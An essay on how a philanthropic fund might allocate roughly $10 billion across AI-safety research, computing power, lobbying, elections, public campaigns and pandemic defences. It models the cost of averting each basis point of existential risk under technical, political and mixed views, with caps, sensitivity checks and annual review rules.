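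Some people doubt that anyone can give away $10 billion well. *$1 billion is not enough; OpenAI Foundation must start spending* argues that the OpenAI Foundation could quickly give at least $2–3 billion through GiveWell and GiveDirectly, which fund health programmes and cash transfers for poor people. A critic replied that giving away billions attracts fraud, and was especially worried that it would produce a lot of mediocre AI safety research. The author agreed that AI safety is a harder field to fund well. So most of the uses that could take billions immediately don't reduce existential risk.

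### The uses side by side

In the table below, capacity is the yearly spending at which the next dollar does half as much good as the first. Most of these figures are rough judgements based on the prices in earlier sections. For example, $300 million a year would pay for 330 to 600 more researchers at METR's full cost per researcher, and $100 million is slightly more than the cost of the largest American awareness campaign found for the 2025 list.

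| Use | Capacity a year | Speed | Chance of harm | Legal container | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and people | $300m | One to three years, longer for training | Medium: can help labs build better products | 501(c)(3) charity | Labs have adopted tests; effect on risk unmeasured |
| Computing power | $200m | Weeks to months | Medium: others can reuse the methods | Charity, or a contract with a lab | Good for problems a computer can score, poor for others |
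| Lobbying | $75m | One to three years per law | Medium: backlash and bad rules | 501(c)(4) organisation | Mixed |
| Elections | $45m | Two-year cycles | High: partisanship and retaliation | Super PAC | Some effect in primaries, almost none in general elections |
| Public campaigns | $100m | Six months for a first test | Medium: backlash | Charity, if it avoids candidates | Good for smoking, none for AI |
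| Stakes and board seats | $100m | Years | High: can speed up the race | LLC, or a foundation within its limits | A few cases, mostly discouraging |
| Shareholder activism | $3m | A year or more | Low | Charity | Companies concede small requests |
| Defences | $620m | Months to buy, longer to distribute | Low | Charity | Good for filters, weak for preventing catastrophe |
| AI shares as a hedge | Up to $700m held, not spent | Up to three years from price rise to results | Medium: losses and conflicts of interest | Any that can hold shares | Models with invented inputs |

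The hedge is a way to hold money until the fund spends it, so it plays no part in the division that follows.

### Three sets of beliefs

The allocation rule is easier to use here if it starts with the cost of averting the first basis point of existential risk. As spending grows, the cost of the next basis point becomes

starting cost × (1 + spending / capacity)

The fund gives each dollar to whichever use has the lowest cost at that moment. Capacity here covers five years, so it is five times the yearly figure.

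In the technical case, safety methods are missing and time is short. Research starts at $54 million per basis point, twice Sempere's median estimate, because half the results would arrive too late. Lobbying starts at $750 million because a law can't require a method that doesn't exist. The wiki model *Safety Spending at Scale* weakly supports this case. In it, the supply of researchers is the main limit until spending reaches about $10 billion a year.

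In the political case, methods exist but companies won't use them unless someone forces them to. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving calls the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* also favours advocacy over technical research, mainly because fewer people work on advocacy. Companies adopt only a tenth as many findings in this case, so research costs $270 million per basis point even when it arrives in time. Lobbying starts at $30 million per basis point.

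The mixed case treats the two views as equally likely and expects transformative AI in about ten years, which leaves enough time for research to arrive. The fund should average the good a dollar does under each view, not the cost per basis point. Spending $1 billion on lobbying at the starting cost would avert 33 basis points of risk if politics is the limit and 1.3 if it isn't. The average is about 17 basis points, or $58 million per basis point.

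| Use | Five-year capacity | Starting cost, technical | Starting cost, political | Starting cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and people | $1.5bn | $54m | $270m | $49m |
| Computing power | $1bn | $50m | $500m | $91m |
| Lobbying | $0.375bn | $750m | $30m | $58m |
| Elections | $0.225bn | $1.8bn | $50m | $97m |
| Public campaigns | $0.5bn | $1bn | $100m | $182m |
| Stakes and board seats | $0.5bn | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
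| Shareholder activism | $0.015bn | $1.1bn | $110m | $200m |
| Defences | $3.1bn | $370m | $370m | $370m |

These costs are assumptions. Several come from the worked examples in earlier sections, but those for computing power and public campaigns are guesses not based on any published estimate.

Without a cap on each use, the formula would put an absurd amount into lobbying in the political case. The total would be about $5 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is more than 13 times what six of the largest AI and technology companies spend. Under the formula, each doubling of a large budget does the same amount of good, however large the budget gets. That is hard to believe of lobbying, because there are only so many legislators to persuade. The fund therefore stops at three times a use's capacity, where the next dollar does a quarter as much good as the first, and moves the rest to the next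 cheapest use.

In the mixed case, the fund also follows Dickens's rule of giving the same amount each year. With ten years to go, it spends $1 billion a year and has $5 billion left after five years, not counting investment returns.

| Use | Technical | Political | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and people | $4.50bn | $2.77bn | $3.41bn |
| Computing power | $3.00bn | $0.54bn | $0.77bn |
| Lobbying | nothing | $1.13bn | $0.67bn |
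| Elections | nothing | $0.68bn | $0.15bn |
| Public campaigns | nothing | $1.50bn | nothing |
| Stakes and board seats | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Shareholder activism | nothing | $0.05bn | nothing |
| Defences | $2.50bn | $3.34bn | nothing |
| Kept for later | nothing | nothing | $5.00bn |

Even a fund convinced that politics is the limiting factor can place only about a third of its money in lobbying, elections and public campaigns, and its largest sum goes to defences. In the mixed case, slower spending lets the fund keep to cheaper uses, so the cost of the next basis point rises only to $161 million, compared with $668 million in the technical case and $769 million in the political case.

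Some of these sums would be hard to spend. The $3 billion for computing power comes to $600 million a year. If all of it went to AI agents and the people who check their work, the fund would need more than 800 expert checkers, over half of the estimated research workforce. The $675 million for elections comes to almost $340 million in each of two election cycles, but by an earlier estimate, there are only enough suitable primaries to spend about $90 million per cycle. A cautious fund would set a lower limit on election spending and spend the difference on defences.

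Wrongly favoring politics does less damage than wrongly favoring technical research. If the fund uses the technical allocation and politics turns out to be the bottleneck, it averts 65% less risk than it could have. If it uses the political allocation and technical work turns out to be the bottleneck, it averts 36% less. The second loss is smaller because lobbying and campaigns reach their ceilings and leave two-thirds of the money for other uses.

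The donor has to choose legal structures for the money before knowing which view is right. The political case needs about $1.8 billion for lobbying and elections, and a charity couldn't legally spend most of that money this way. A donor who is unsure should keep that much outside charities and donor-advised funds, even if that means losing a tax deduction.

### Changing one input by a factor of three

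If defences cut the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, as initially assumed, they cost $370 million per basis point. If they cut it by three-tenths, the cost falls to $123 million per basis point.

| Beliefs | Defences | Research and people | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | $2.5bn, unchanged | $4.5bn, unchanged | None |
| Political | From $3.3bn to $6.2bn | From $2.8bn to $0.6bn | Computing power falls to nothing; campaigns fall slightly |
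| Mixed | From nothing to $0.6bn | From $3.4bn to $3.0bn | Computing power, lobbying and elections fall slightly |

This change moves almost $3 billion in the political case but nothing in the technical case, where research and computing power still reach their ceilings first. A fund that leans towards the political view should pay for distribution drills and filter tests before it orders tens of millions of respirators, because the results of the drills and tests could change its biggest grants.

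### How the fund would notice it was going wrong

Once a year the fund should review which view the evidence supports. If frontier labs refuse a cheap safeguard that has passed independent tests, the main obstacle is probably political, and the fund should shift the next year's grants towards the political allocation. If a legislature requires a safeguard and no developer can build one that works, the fund should shift money towards research.

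Attention is a poor measure of progress. Muehlhauser notes that public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence for the risk is unclear, and he credits dozens of people with much of the concrete progress on the worst risks. The fund should count what other people have adopted from its programmes, such as tests that labs run before a release and clauses that become law. If nothing from a programme has been adopted after three years, the fund should halve its budget unless outside reviewers can explain the delay.

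Because rapid growth can hide waste, each year the fund could audit a random 5% of its grants and pay outsiders who show how a grantee can meet its targets without doing useful work. In the dispute over the OpenAI Foundation, the author thought keeping fraud and waste below 10% was a reasonable aim. If audits find more than that, the fund should stop increasing its grants until it finds the cause. It should also check where each year's new researchers came from. If more than half left other safety groups, the money is mostly raising pay, and the next increase should go to training or defences.

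The fund also needs to monitor its grantmakers. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oli argues that professional grantmakers lose touch because they don't do the work themselves. He thinks Coefficient Giving's staff used to guard against this by publishing their ideas, but have stopped. The fund could publish its reasons for every grant above $10 million, along with a forecast of what the grant will achieve. If it fails to do this for a tenth of those grants, or if its forecasts are no more accurate than predicting that every project will fail, it should give part of the budget to independent grantmakers.

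The best division can change as other donors give more. *The third wave of American philanthropy* estimates that donors whose wealth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic may aim to give $37 billion a year, though actual spending could be much lower. If 1% of that went to safety research, the field would receive $1.85 billion over five years. In the mixed case, the fund should then cut its own research spending from $3.4 billion to about $2.65 billion and move most of the difference to computing power and lobbying.

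The $5 billion reserve needs its own trigger for faster spending. If experts begin to accept the papers that AI agents write in tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, AI may soon speed up its own development, so the fund should shorten its forecast. On a three-year forecast, it would spend a third of its remaining money each year instead of $1 billion.
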